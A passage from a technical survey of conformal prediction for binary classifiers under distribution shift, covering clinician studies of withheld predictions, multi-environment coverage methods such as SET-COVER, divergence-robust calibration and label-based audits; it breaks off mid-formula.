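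The paper is also inconsistent about which parameters are hidden. The main text lists energy and both angles as nuisance parameters. The appendix treats the angles as known, since they are fairly easy to estimate, and gives them to the classifier, which leaves only energy hidden. The problem is harder if the angles are hidden, because the thresholds must then be safe for every combination of energy and direction. With known angles, the method could set thresholds for the observed direction and take the worst case over energy alone.

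### When people make the final decision

A two-label answer often passes the decision to a person. In the balanced bell-curve example, 5% of inputs get a wrong single label and 31.1% get both labels. If an expert decides the two-label cases with error rate r, the total error rate is

5% + 31.1% × r.

With r = 20%, the total is 11.2%. With r = 35%, it is 15.9%, the same as for the forced classifier, so referring cases to the expert does not reduce the total.

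Researchers often estimate r from decisions that people made without AI, assuming that an abstention leaves their judgement unchanged. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a randomised study of 259 clinicians. The clinicians treated fictionalised versions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Whether a patient has each condition is a separate yes-or-no question, so withholding the prediction for one condition is similar to answering {0,1}.

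Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the predictions. For the other, the system withheld predictions likely to do harm and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to select these predictions, about 89% of which were wrong. The table covers only treatment decisions for which the system showed or withheld one of these predictions, and the corresponding decisions made without AI.

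| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about their usual rate, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI (42% versus 31%, a statistically significant difference). Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians may have taken the abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions with visible predictions.

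Experience with decision-support tools may limit the increase in missed treatments when predictions are withheld. Among clinicians who had never used such a tool, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with withheld predictions than without AI, and among those who had, it was 2 points higher. The study didn't test this difference for significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

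Results may be better when there is only one question to answer. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied people who judged whether wildlife-camera images contained animals, after an AI system had deferred the uncertain ones. According to Jabbour and colleagues' summary, deferral reduced the harm from inaccurate AI.

Other trials compare prediction sets with other displays, but their tasks have many labels. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks with 10 or 20 labels each. Participants got no help, the model's three most likely labels, or a conformal set with about the same coverage as those three labels. Conformal sets led to higher accuracy than either alternative on all three tasks. For classifying emotions in online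 comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. Conformal sets didn't consistently make people faster, and on two of the tasks the model's top label alone was more accurate than people with any of the displays.

The advantage of conformal sets over the other displays was largest when the set contained a single label. This is relevant to binary classifiers because a two-label set doesn't narrow down the options and can only warn the user that the case is difficult.

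In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), 600 people labelled images from 1,000 classes with no help, the model's top label, its top ten labels or a conformal set. The top labels came with estimated probabilities. On easy images, people with conformal sets did no better, and sometimes worse, than those with the top labels. Conformal sets, especially small ones, had some advantage on images altered with effects such as blur or snow.

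*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no single best way for people to use a prediction set, because it doesn't show how plausible each label is. It also warns that users may mistake 95% coverage, which is an average over many cases, for the probability that one particular set contains the true label. A calibrated probability, which matches how often the label is true, is easier to combine with the harm of each kind of error. Suppose missing a disease is ten times as harmful as treating a healthy patient. The doctor should then treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 1/11, or about 9%.

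But probabilities depend on the class frequencies, so the right decision can change with them. In the bell-curve example, if the classes are equally common, a patient at x = 0.3 has a 65% probability of disease and the doctor should treat. If only one person in twenty is sick, the probability is 8.8%, just too low to justify treatment. The class-specific prediction set is {0,1} in both populations.

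## Environments absent from training

In the T-cell test, the training data contained all four batch protocols, and only their proportions could change. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) similarly studies test environments that combine known domains in new proportions. As with the nuisance-aware sets, a rule that covers 95% of each class in every known environment also does so in any mixture of them. This guarantee doesn't extend to a new hospital whose scanners, staff and patients differ from those of every hospital in the training data.

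### Counting the environments where a rule fails

*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) assumes that the training environments and the new environment are drawn independently from the same distribution D over environments. Each environment e, such as a hospital, has its own distribution P_e of inputs and labels. The training data record each example's environment, but the classifier doesn't need this information to make predictions.

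A rule H fails in environment e if its miss rate for any class reaches the limit α:

max_y P_e(y ∉ H(X) | Y = y) ≥ α.

The aim is to minimize the share of failing environments, P_{e∼D}(H fails in e), without returning needlessly large sets. With α = 10%, a hospital counts as a failure if the rule misses 12% of its sick patients, even if it never misses a healthy one. The worst-case rule for a recorded nuisance parameter protects every hospital within the recorded range of conditions, whereas this approach allows some hospitals to fail.

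### How many environments a learner needs

A rule may work in every training hospital only because it happens to suit those hospitals. To limit this risk, Tsibulsky and colleagues adapt the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, replacing individual inputs with environments. A family of rules shatters a group of environments if, for every subset of the group, some rule in the family fails in exactly the environments in that subset. The VC dimension v is the size of the largest group that the family can shatter.

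If v is finite, a number of training environments of order

(v + log(1/δ))/ε²

is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every rule's share of failures in training is within ε of its share under D. If v is infinite, no number of environments gives this assurance for every D.

Linear rules, which include a label on one side of a flat boundary, show how much the answer depends on the environments. With a single measurement, the boundary is a cut-off. For rules that include label 1 above the cut-off, each hospital has a highest cut-off that still captures enough of its class 1, and a rule that works in the hospital with the lowest such cut-off works in all of them. Rules that include label 1 below the cut-off also have one such critical hospital. Each label therefore has at most two critical environments, so these rules can shatter at most four environments with two labels.

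With two or more measurements, linear rules can shatter any number of environments. The proof places the inputs on a circle, so that a rule whose boundary passes through the centre includes label y on half of it. Rotating the boundary slightly drops a thin slice at one end of that half and adds another at the opposite end. In every environment, a central part of the circle that the rule always includes contains just under the required share of class y. The rest of class y's required share lies in the thin slices, each of which has probability only in a chosen group of environments. At each position of the boundary, the rule reaches the required coverage in one group and falls just short in the other environments. With enough slices, there is a position for every possible group.

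Suppose there are 40 such hospitals, all equally likely, and the training data come from 20 of them. Some linear rule works in all 20 and fails in the other 20, so a rule can work in every training hospital and still fail in 50% of all hospitals. These hospitals are very contrived, since 40 of them can form about a trillion different groups, but the example shows that the environments must be restricted in some way.

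### The Gaussian assumption

Tsibulsky and colleagues study the case where the inputs of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution in every environment. The centre μ_e may differ freely between environments, but the covariance matrix, which describes the spread and correlations of the input features, must be the same up to a scaling factor σ_e.

Suppose a linear rule includes label y when θ·x > 0. Its coverage of class y in environment e reaches 1 − α exactly when

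θ·μ_e − c·√σ_e·√(θᵀΣθ) ≥ 0,

where Σ is the shared covariance matrix and c is the matching point of the standard bell curve, 1.28 for α = 10%. For d measurements, μ_e and √σ_e are d + 1 numbers that describe the environment, and the condition is linear in them. Each environment is therefore a point in d + 1 dimensions, and each rule divides these points with a flat boundary. Such boundaries can shatter at most d + 1 points.

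With K labels, it follows that a number of training environments of order

K²·(d + log(K/δ))/ε²

is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, any linear rule that fails in none of the training environments then fails in at most a share ε of new ones. For two labels, ten measurements, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the expression is about 5,500, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The true requirement is probably much lower, because standard learning theory replaces ε² with roughly ε for rules that have no failures in training.

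This result assumes that coverage within each training environment is known exactly. With finite samples, Tsibulsky and colleagues allow the miss rate to exceed α by a margin ε₁, and the number of examples needed per class and environment grows as 1/ε₁². More patients from the same hospital improve the coverage estimate for that hospital, but they can't replace data from additional hospitals.

### What a new hospital can expect

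Suppose the theorem applies with α and ε both equal to 10%. Then at least 90% of new hospitals have miss rates below 10% in each class, but the theorem doesn't identify them or limit the miss rates in the others. If the rule missed every sick patient in those other hospitals, average coverage of sick patients across hospitals could be as low as 0.9 × 90%, or 81%.

The guarantee also depends on D. If all the training hospitals are large teaching hospitals in one country, a small rural clinic elsewhere does not come from the same distribution. The failure rate among such clinics could be 100%.

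A user with a fixed rule can avoid the Gaussian assumption by testing the rule in environments not used to build it. If the rule fails in at least 10% of environments, the chance of seeing no failures in 29 independent ones is at most 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. The test also requires enough labelled examples in each environment to tell whether the rule fails there.

### Training with SET-COVER

SET-COVER (SET Coverage Optimized with Empirical Robustness) is the training method that Tsibulsky and colleagues propose. Ideally, it would minimise the average set size subject to a limit α on the miss rate for every class in every training environment. As in Kalan and colleagues' constrained training, hinge losses replace the exact counts of labels and misses:

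1. Build a network with one output f_y(x) per label. The prediction set includes label y when f_y(x) ≥ 0.
2. Give each pair of environment e and label y a weight C_{e,y}. The experiments start every weight at 5.
3. For each batch of examples, add up two penalties. An example whose true label is not y contributes max(0, 1 + f_y(x)), which discourages wrong labels. An example from environment e whose true label is y contributes C_{e,y}·max(0, 1 − f_y(x)), which discourages misses.
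4. Adjust the network by gradient descent to reduce the total.
5. At regular intervals, and after each pass through the data, measure the coverage of each class in each training environment.
6. Multiply C_{e,y} by 1 plus the shortfall from the target, and double the result if coverage is below the target. Return to step 3.

For example, if the target is 90% and coverage of tumours is 80% for one patient, the corresponding weight is multiplied by 2 × 1.10 = 2.2. If coverage is 95%, the weight is multiplied by 0.95. The method therefore raises weights quickly when coverage is too low and lowers them slowly once it is high enough.

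The original optimisation problem also counts the true label in the set-size penalty. Tsibulsky and colleagues excluded the true label from that penalty because this made training more stable. Training took about 30% longer than for an ordinary classifier.

SET-COVER measures coverage on its own training examples, so it has no finite-sample guarantee like that of split calibration.

### Thresholds from the hardest environment

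Tsibulsky and colleagues compare SET-COVER with a simpler method they call robust conformal prediction. It trains one ordinary classifier on the pooled data and finds a threshold for each label in each training environment. It then keeps the most lenient threshold for each label, like the calibration in cells described earlier.

A ranking argument like the one for split calibration shows what this method could guarantee. Suppose the classifier was trained on other environments, and we know the exact threshold each of m calibration environments needs. A new environment fails for label y only if it needs a more lenient threshold than all m of them. Its threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1, so this happens with probability at most 1/(m + 1). With two labels, the probability of failure is at most 2/(m + 1), or 10% for 19 environments. The argument requires no Gaussian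 assumption, and far fewer environments are enough because the method learns only one threshold per label instead of a whole rule.

In the paper, however, the same environments supply the training data and the thresholds, which may therefore be too strict for a new environment.

Covering every known environment can also make the sets large. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that an environment with widely spread outcomes makes the sets larger for all the others. If different environments favour different outcomes, a set that provides coverage in all of them may have to be larger than the set for any single environment.

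### Results on four benchmarks

The main experiments used data from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for real-world distribution shifts, with a target of 90% coverage for each class in each environment:

- Camelyon contains patches of tissue scans from 43 patients at five hospitals. The task is to detect tumours, and each patient is an environment.
- FMoW contains satellite images of three types of land or building use. Each combination of region and year is an environment.
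- iWildCam contains photographs of three kinds of animal, and each camera location is an environment.
- Amazon contains product reviews with one to five stars, and each reviewer is an environment.

The table gives the share of new environments in which every class reached 90% coverage, with the average set size in the median environment in brackets. The pooling methods, adapted from work by Dunn and colleagues, are designed to reach 90% coverage only on average over environments.

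| Method | Camelyon | FMoW | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced classifier | 63% (1.00) | 8% (1.00) | 71% (1.00) |
| Pooling, calibrated on the training environments | 45% (1.07) | 7% (1.01) | 53% (0.92) |
| Pooling, calibrated on separate environments | 33% (1.24) | 23% (1.10) | 73% (1.14) |
| Robust conformal | 93% (1.79) | 43% (1.17) | 86% (2.00) |
| SET-COVER | 71% (1.05) | 72% (1.10) | 82% (1.01) |

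Camelyon is the only binary task of the four. SET-COVER reached the coverage target for 71% of new patients and the forced classifier for 63%, but these figures varied by 14 and 11 percentage points over five repetitions, so the difference may be due to chance. Robust conformal prediction reached the target for 93% of patients, but it returned both labels for at least 79% of patches in the median patient. The experiment doesn't test coverage at new hospitals, because a random split can put patients from the same hospital in both training and test data.

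The best evidence for SET-COVER comes from FMoW, where it reached the target in more environments than robust conformal prediction and returned smaller sets. With 20 training environments and three labels, the ranking argument would limit the expected failure rate of robust conformal prediction to 3/21, or 14%, but the method failed in 57% of new environments. Likely causes are the reuse of training environments to set the thresholds and sampling error in the coverage estimates. Calibrating robust conformal prediction on separate environments would make the comparison fairer.

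When Tsibulsky and colleagues raised the coverage target to 95%, robust conformal prediction met it in 64% of FMoW environments, with a set size of 2.13 out of three labels. SET-COVER met it in 53%, with a set size of 1.22.

On the Amazon dataset, also with a 95% target, SET-COVER met it for 97% of new reviewers with about three of the five labels. Robust conformal prediction met it for all reviewers, but with an average of 4.69 labels. The forced classifier met it for 69%, which is surprisingly high for a five-label task. Tsibulsky and colleagues dropped every combination of reviewer and rating with fewer than 100 reviews, so many reviewers probably had only one rating left. Always predicting five stars would give perfect coverage for anyone whose remaining reviews all had five stars.

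Tsibulsky and colleagues also simulated two classes with normally distributed inputs whose covariance matrices varied randomly between environments, which violates the theorem's assumption. With ten measurements and 25 training environments, SET-COVER reached 90% coverage in 92% of new environments and robust conformal prediction did so in 94%, with set sizes of 1.23 and 1.24. With 50 measurements, the share of new environments reaching 90% coverage fell to 68% for SET-COVER and 71% for robust conformal prediction.

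### Coverage on average over environments

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, also assume that environments come from a common distribution. They guarantee coverage for a random example from a random new environment, which is weaker than limiting the share of environments where coverage is too low. For instance, a rule that misses 1% of cases in nine out of ten hospitals and 41% in the tenth has an average miss rate of 5%. With the same average, up to half of all hospitals could have a miss rate of 10%.

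Pooling all the calibration examples and treating them as independent draws breaks the usual proof, because examples from one hospital resemble each other. Dunn and colleagues offer several alternatives, including these three:

- **CDF pooling** computes the distribution of scores in each environment, averages these distributions with equal weights, and takes the threshold from the average. Coverage approaches the target as the number of environments grows.
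- **Single subsampling** draws one example at random from each environment. These examples are independent draws from the same distribution as an example from a new environment, so ordinary conformal calibration gives coverage of at least 1 − α for any number of environments.
- **Repeated subsampling** does this many times and averages the p-values, which makes the result less dependent on one random draw. The proof guarantees only 1 − 2α, although coverage was close to 1 − α in practice.

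"Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models" recommends CDF pooling for users who can accept an approximate guarantee and repeated subsampling for those who can't. For a binary classifier with one threshold per class, single subsampling needs at least 19 environments per class at α = 5%, as in split calibration. If the environments were ten hospitals, every prediction set would be {0,1}, even if each hospital supplied thousands of examples.

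### Protection within a distance of the source

If the training data don't record environments, a user can instead protect against every distribution close enough to the source. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, measure closeness with an f-divergence, a family of distances based on the density ratio w between target and source. One member is the chi-squared divergence,

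½·E_source[(w − 1)²].

The user chooses a radius ρ, and the method provides marginal coverage of 1 − α for every target distribution whose divergence from the source is at most ρ. It makes no assumption about which part of the distribution changes.

Only the scores of the true labels matter for coverage. For a given threshold, they fall into two groups, covered and missed, and the worst shift moves as much probability as ρ allows from the covered group to the missed one. If source coverage is β, the lowest possible target coverage is the smallest z for which

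β·f(z/β) + (1 − β)·f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

For the chi-squared divergence, f(t) = ½(t − 1)², and the solution is

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. The worst-case quantile is the lowest threshold that gives 1 − α coverage for every permitted target. Cauchois and colleagues prove that it equals an ordinary quantile of the source scores at a stricter level, the β at which g(β) = 1 − α. The method is therefore split calibration with a higher coverage target.

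The table shows the cost for the two equally common bell curves, with a worst-case target of 95%.

| Radius ρ | Source coverage needed | Two-label answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 31% |
| 0.01 | 97.3% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 80% |

A radius of 0.5 is not extreme. In the earlier example of a hospital and a clinic for the elderly, the density ratio was 0.5 for 80% of the hospital's patients and 3 for the other 20%, which gives a divergence of ½(0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4) = 0.5. Protecting against every shift of this size with a finite threshold also requires more than 400 calibration examples.

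The finite-sample guarantee is below 1 − α by an amount of order 1/n, and a small correction to the level removes this gap. If the real shift is larger than ρ, coverage declines gradually. With plenty of data, a classifier calibrated for ρ = 0.01 still has at least 90% coverage at a divergence of 0.1, compared with 85% for one without protection against shift.

### Choosing the radius

Nobody can read the size of a future shift from the source data alone. Cauchois and colleagues assume that future data could differ from the calibration set as much as parts of the calibration set differ from the whole. Their procedure looks for hard regions:

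1. Choose a random direction in the input space, and consider every slab perpendicular to it that contains at least a given share of the calibration examples, such as a third.
2. Find the slab with the lowest coverage.
3. Repeat for many directions, and raise the threshold until even the worst slab has 1 − α coverage in most of them, for example 95%.
4. Convert the threshold into the corresponding radius ρ.

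A faster version regresses the scores on the inputs, using half of the calibration data, to find the direction in which scores rise most. It then sets the threshold with the other half. Both versions choose the radius by looking for changes in the mix of inputs, but the radius also protects against other changes of the same size. Neither version guarantees that a new environment lies within the radius.

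Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on newly collected test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ordinary split calibration had 88% coverage instead of 95% on the new CIFAR-10 images, and 80% instead of 90% on the new ImageNet images. The robust method raised coverage on both, and they describe its sets as not substantially larger. However, the bell-curve table shows that the sets can be much larger when the classes overlap and the radius is large.

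The guarantee can also be much more conservative than a particular shift requires. In an experiment with numerical outcomes on data about aircraft wings, a radius of 0.01 was enough to keep average coverage above 95%, although the measured divergence was 3.65. The shift was large but evidently not in the worst direction for coverage.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises the method for treating changes in the inputs and changes in the labels given the inputs as one joint shift. It proposes handling them separately to get more efficient prediction sets. In the bell-curve example, if the source has 95% class 0 and the target has equal classes, the chi-squared divergence is 2.1. A threshold that protects against every shift of that size would return both labels for most inputs. A user who knows that only the class frequencies have changed can instead use class-specific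 thresholds, which need no extra margin.

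## Shifts of unknown form

Corrections for label or covariate shift require the user to know which part of the distribution stays the same, and SET-COVER requires training environments that resemble the new one. Several papers from 2026 show that prediction sets can fail badly without such knowledge.

### Coverage that falls without warning

In *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) calibrated a rule-based classifier for 90% coverage on seven tabular datasets, then added random noise to every feature of the test inputs. When the noise had the same standard deviation as the feature, accuracy fell to 50.2%. Split conformal sets with a single threshold covered only 55.0% of the true labels, but their average size barely changed, at 1.09 labels.

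Something similar happens in the balanced bell-curve example if we add noise with the same standard deviation as x. The cut-offs at −0.645 and 0.645 then cover 83% of each class instead of 95%. The share of two-label answers falls from 31% to 25%, because the noise moves many inputs out of the overlap to where the classifier gives one label. A user who saw only the answers would think the inputs had become easier.

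Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tested a score that depends on how well the input fits the training data. Inputs outside the training range activate the classifier's rules only weakly, which makes every label more plausible. With this score, coverage at the same noise level was 77.3%, and the average set grew from 1.35 to 4.10 labels. The growth is a useful warning of shift, but coverage was still well below 90%. The score helped less in a milder test on ten datasets, with training on the lower half of one feature's range and testing on the upper half. Coverage was 69.7%, compared with 66.7% for ordinary conformal sets.

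### Failing classes behind a good average

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage for each class, with a 90% target. All the thresholds in the table come from source data. The first two rows cover recognising human actions from joint positions, and the last two cover recognising objects in images.

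| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold per class | Average set size, one threshold and one per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 60 | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.85, 4.74 |
| New dataset and sensor | 5 | 50.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.72, 0.75 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.56, 3.31 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.88, 13.93 |

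In the clip-art test, overall coverage was well above the target, but one class had only 19% coverage. Class-specific thresholds mostly fixed this, but they made almost no difference with the new sensor. In the sketch test, they raised coverage of the worst class but lowered average coverage over the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%. The source thresholds did not show in advance which outcome to expect.

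Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, found the same pattern in three families of vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. They calibrated on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and tested on sketches of the same kinds. Overall coverage was about 86%, against a target of 90%, but the worst classes had no coverage.

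With 1,000 classes, the lowest measured coverage will always be low partly by chance, so Sharma and Dutta counted the classes with coverage below 70%. Almost no class with a true coverage of 90% would fall below that level by chance, but 10% to 12% of all classes did. Raising the coverage target was not a practical remedy. At a target of 99.9%, one model's worst class still had only 31% coverage, with an average of 453 labels per set. Larger models were more accurate on the sketches but had a similar share of classes below 70%.

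The failing classes were mostly those that the models classified poorly in the sketches. A class's coverage correlated at about 0.7 with accuracy on its sketches, but at most 0.19 with any source measurement that Sharma and Dutta tried. The user would therefore need labelled sketches to find the failing classes.

### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

Han, Qu and colleagues prove that, under unrestricted shift, source labels and unlimited unlabelled target inputs are not enough to determine the right threshold for each class.

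Suppose a hospital uses an old classifier on new patients and wants 90% coverage in each class. Of the new scans, 40% look like typical healthy cases (label 0) and 40% like typical disease (label 1), and the classifier gives the right label a probability of at least 0.9 on all of these. The other 20% come from a new scanner and look unfamiliar. For them, the classifier gives label 0 a probability of 0.7 and label 1 a probability of 0.3. Consider two possible worlds:

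| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True label of the unfamiliar scans | all 0 | all 1 |
| Highest safe probability threshold for label 0 | 0.7 | at least 0.9 |
| Highest safe probability threshold for label 1 | at least 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Answer for unfamiliar scans with these thresholds | {0} | {1} |

The two worlds have the same source data and target scans and differ only in the hidden labels. To be safe in both worlds, a user must include label 0 at a probability of 0.7 and label 1 at 0.3, so every unfamiliar scan gets both labels. The average set then has 1.2 labels, although a single label would be enough in either world.

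Could a cleverer rule avoid this cost? Let a be the probability that a rule includes label 1 for an unfamiliar scan. This probability is the same in both worlds, because the rule has the same information in each. Let m be the share of target inputs that are unfamiliar, and let θ be the share of class 1 that these inputs make up in world B. Even if the rule includes label 1 for every familiar member of the class, its coverage of class 1 in world B is at most

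θ·a + (1 − θ).

For coverage of at least 1 − α, we therefore need

a ≥ 1 − α/θ.

In world A, no unfamiliar scan belongs to class 1. Removing label 1 from their prediction sets would leave coverage unchanged and reduce the average set size by

m·a ≥ m·(1 − α/θ).

In the example, m is 0.2 and θ is 1/3, so a must be at least 0.7 and the rule returns at least 0.14 unnecessary labels per input in world A. By the same argument, the rule must include label 0 for at least 70% of unfamiliar scans. At least 40% of these scans therefore get both labels, even if the rule makes random choices. The minimum number of unnecessary labels is positive whenever θ is greater than α.

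The earlier impossibility result for coverage at every input relied on inputs practically never repeating. This one holds even if they do repeat, because a million unlabelled copies of each scan would not reveal which world is real. A justified assumption can rule out one of the worlds. Under covariate shift, for example, labels from similar source scans, if there were any, would show which world is real.

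Sharma and Dutta tested two methods that use unlabelled target images. The first, which aligns the model's scores for source and target images, restored overall coverage on the sketches to about 90%, but coverage of the worst class was still zero. The second sets a threshold for each class by treating the model's predictions as true labels. Overall coverage fell to between 61% and 71%, because the predictions are wrong most often in the classes that need the largest corrections.

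### An audit with target labels

If the user can obtain labels for some target inputs, ordinary split calibration for each class restores coverage on average over calibration sets. Han, Qu and colleagues propose an audit with a stronger guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, the thresholds it produces give coverage of at least 1 − α in every class at once. With K classes, the audit sets the threshold for each class as follows:

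1. Collect m labelled target examples of the class and compute the scores of their true labels.
2. Set the permitted failure probability for the class to δ/(2K).
3. Find the smallest k for which a binomial variable with m trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k with probability no greater than δ/(2K).
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold. If no k from 1 to m qualifies, the threshold is infinite.

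To see why this works, let q be the lowest threshold that covers 1 − α of the class. The audit fails only if its threshold is below q, which means at least k of the m scores are below q. Each score is below q with probability at most 1 − α, so step 3 limits the chance of this to δ/(2K). The probability that the audit fails for any of the K classes is therefore at most δ/2. The other half of δ is for a second guarantee, that the thresholds are not much higher than necessary.

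The largest possible k is m, and the probability that all m trials succeed is (1 − α)^m. A finite threshold therefore requires

(1 − α)^m ≤ δ/(2K), or m ≥ log(δ/(2K))/log(1 − α).

For two classes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is log(0.0125)/log(0.9) = 41.6. The audit therefore needs at least 42 labels per class, or 84 in total, compared with nine per class for ordinary split calibration. At α = 0.05, it needs at least 86 per class. If class 1 makes up only 5% of the population, the user has to label 840 random inputs on average to find 42 from that class.

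With the minimum number of labels, the threshold is usually much too conservative. The table shows the average coverage for two classes and how many two-label answers the balanced bell-curve example would have at that coverage.

| Target labels per class | Threshold | Average coverage | Two-label answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | infinite | 100% | 100% |
| 42 | largest score | 97.7% | 47% |
| 100 | fourth-largest score | 96.0% | 36% |
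| 200 | eleventh-largest score | 94.5% | 29% |
| unlimited | exact | 90% | 14% |

Han, Qu and colleagues prove that the number of labels per class needed to get within ε of the right thresholds grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many labels. No method that sets a threshold for each class can improve on this rate in general. The proof uses two target distributions that are very hard to tell apart. For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of label 1 falls from 55% to 45% across this range in one distribution and rises from 45% to 55% in the other. If the input is used as the score for label 1, the correct thresholds are 0.890 and 0.908. Telling the two distributions apart reliably takes hundreds of labels. A gentler slope brings the thresholds closer together but increases the number of labels needed by a larger factor.

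### The audit on 60 actions

Han, Qu and colleagues tested the audit on the first shift in their table, where the classifier must recognise 60 actions performed by new people. With 60 classes, a 90% target and δ = 0.05, finite thresholds require 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. They drew the labels 200 times from a pool and measured coverage on separate examples.

Ordinary class-specific calibration on the target did not help when there were few labelled examples. With 19 per class, coverage of the weakest tenth of classes averaged 75.7%, with 7.04 labels per prediction set. The source thresholds did better, with 79.3% coverage and 4.61 labels per set, because they were calibrated on about 334 examples per class. The target thresholds did better than the source thresholds once there were about 42 labelled examples per class, which matches the minimum for two classes only by coincidence.

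The audit's stronger guarantee required larger sets. With 79 labels per class, they were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels. The ratio fell to 2.9 with 99 labels and 2.25 with 149. Measured coverage was above 90% in all 60 classes in 91% of the repetitions with 79 labels, 81% with 99 and 78% with 149. These figures are consistent with the 95% guarantee, because each class had a limited number of test examples, and random error can easily push one of 60 estimates below 90%.

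With two classes, the audit has far fewer thresholds to protect at once.

### Predicting the old model's mistakes

Good thresholds keep coverage on target, but they can't correct a model that no longer recognises difficult inputs. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use some of the target labels to train a second model, which predicts when the old one is wrong. For two classes, the basic method works as follows:

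1. Split the labelled target examples at random into two parts.
2. For each example in the first part, record whether the old model's preferred label is correct.
3. Train an audit model on these records. Its output r(x) estimates the probability that the old model is right at x. It can use the input itself, the old model's confidence, and the distance from x to the old training data.
4. Give the old model's preferred label the probability r(x) and the other label the probability 1 − r(x).
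5. Compute scores from these new probabilities on the second part, and set the threshold by ordinary split calibration.

Suppose the old model gives label 1 a probability of 95%, but according to the audit model it is right only 30% of the time on inputs like this one. The new probabilities are 30% for label 1 and 70% for label 0, so label 0 becomes the preferred label. When r(x) is close to 50%, the answer usually includes both labels.

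With two labels, predicting whether the old model is right is equivalent to predicting the label, because the old model's prediction and whether it is right together determine the true label. The audit model is therefore a new classifier that takes the old one's output as an extra input. With many labels, predicting mistakes is the easier task, because the audit model only has to output yes or no.

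As with ordinary split calibration, marginal coverage on the target is at least 1 − α until the target shifts again, however poor the audit model is. This guarantee doesn't apply to each class separately, but it would if step 5 calibrated a threshold for each class.

A second version groups inputs by how reliable the audit model estimates them to be, and guarantees coverage for each group. With a single cutoff of 0.7, for example, it calibrates inputs with r(x) up to 0.7 separately from the rest. With several cutoffs the groups overlap, and the method fits one threshold function for all of them by minimising the pinball loss.

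This guarantee is exact for groups based on the estimated reliability. If we group inputs by the old model's true reliability instead, coverage of a group is at least

1 − α − (1 + α) · P(an input is in the wrong group) / P(the group).

For example, suppose α is 10%, the truly unreliable inputs make up 20% of the target, and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs in the wrong group. Guaranteed coverage is then 90% − 1.1 × 2%/20%, or 79%, for the unreliable group and 87% for the reliable group. The audit model must therefore be very accurate when a group is small.

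The most relevant experiment for binary classifiers used the Camelyon tumour scans. The old model came from one hospital, and 10% of the target images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled target images and a 90% coverage target, every method had the right marginal coverage. Ordinary split calibration gave too little coverage on images where the old model was unreliable. Retraining on the target labels produced overly large sets that also failed to distinguish reliable from unreliable images. The audited methods raised coverage on the unreliable images, and their sets were about as small as those from ordinary calibration.

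The retrained model was a deep network with the same architecture as the old one, and 2,000 images is a small training set for such a network. With only two labels, the two tasks are equivalent, so the audit model's advantage probably comes from the information it takes from the old model. A small classifier trained to predict the label from the same information might do just as well.

Results were similar on simulated data with five classes and on photographs of ten kinds of object, where a tenth of the photographs had reduced contrast. Zhou and colleagues note that the method depends on a good audit model, which is hard to train with very few labels, especially since some labels must be kept for calibration.

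### Labels that arrive after each answer

In some applications, the true label becomes known soon after each prediction. A spam filter's user, for example, may correct its mistakes every day. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this feedback to adjust the error level. At time t, the classifier sets its threshold at the 1 − α_t quantile of the calibration scores. Once the true label is known, the error level becomes

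α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

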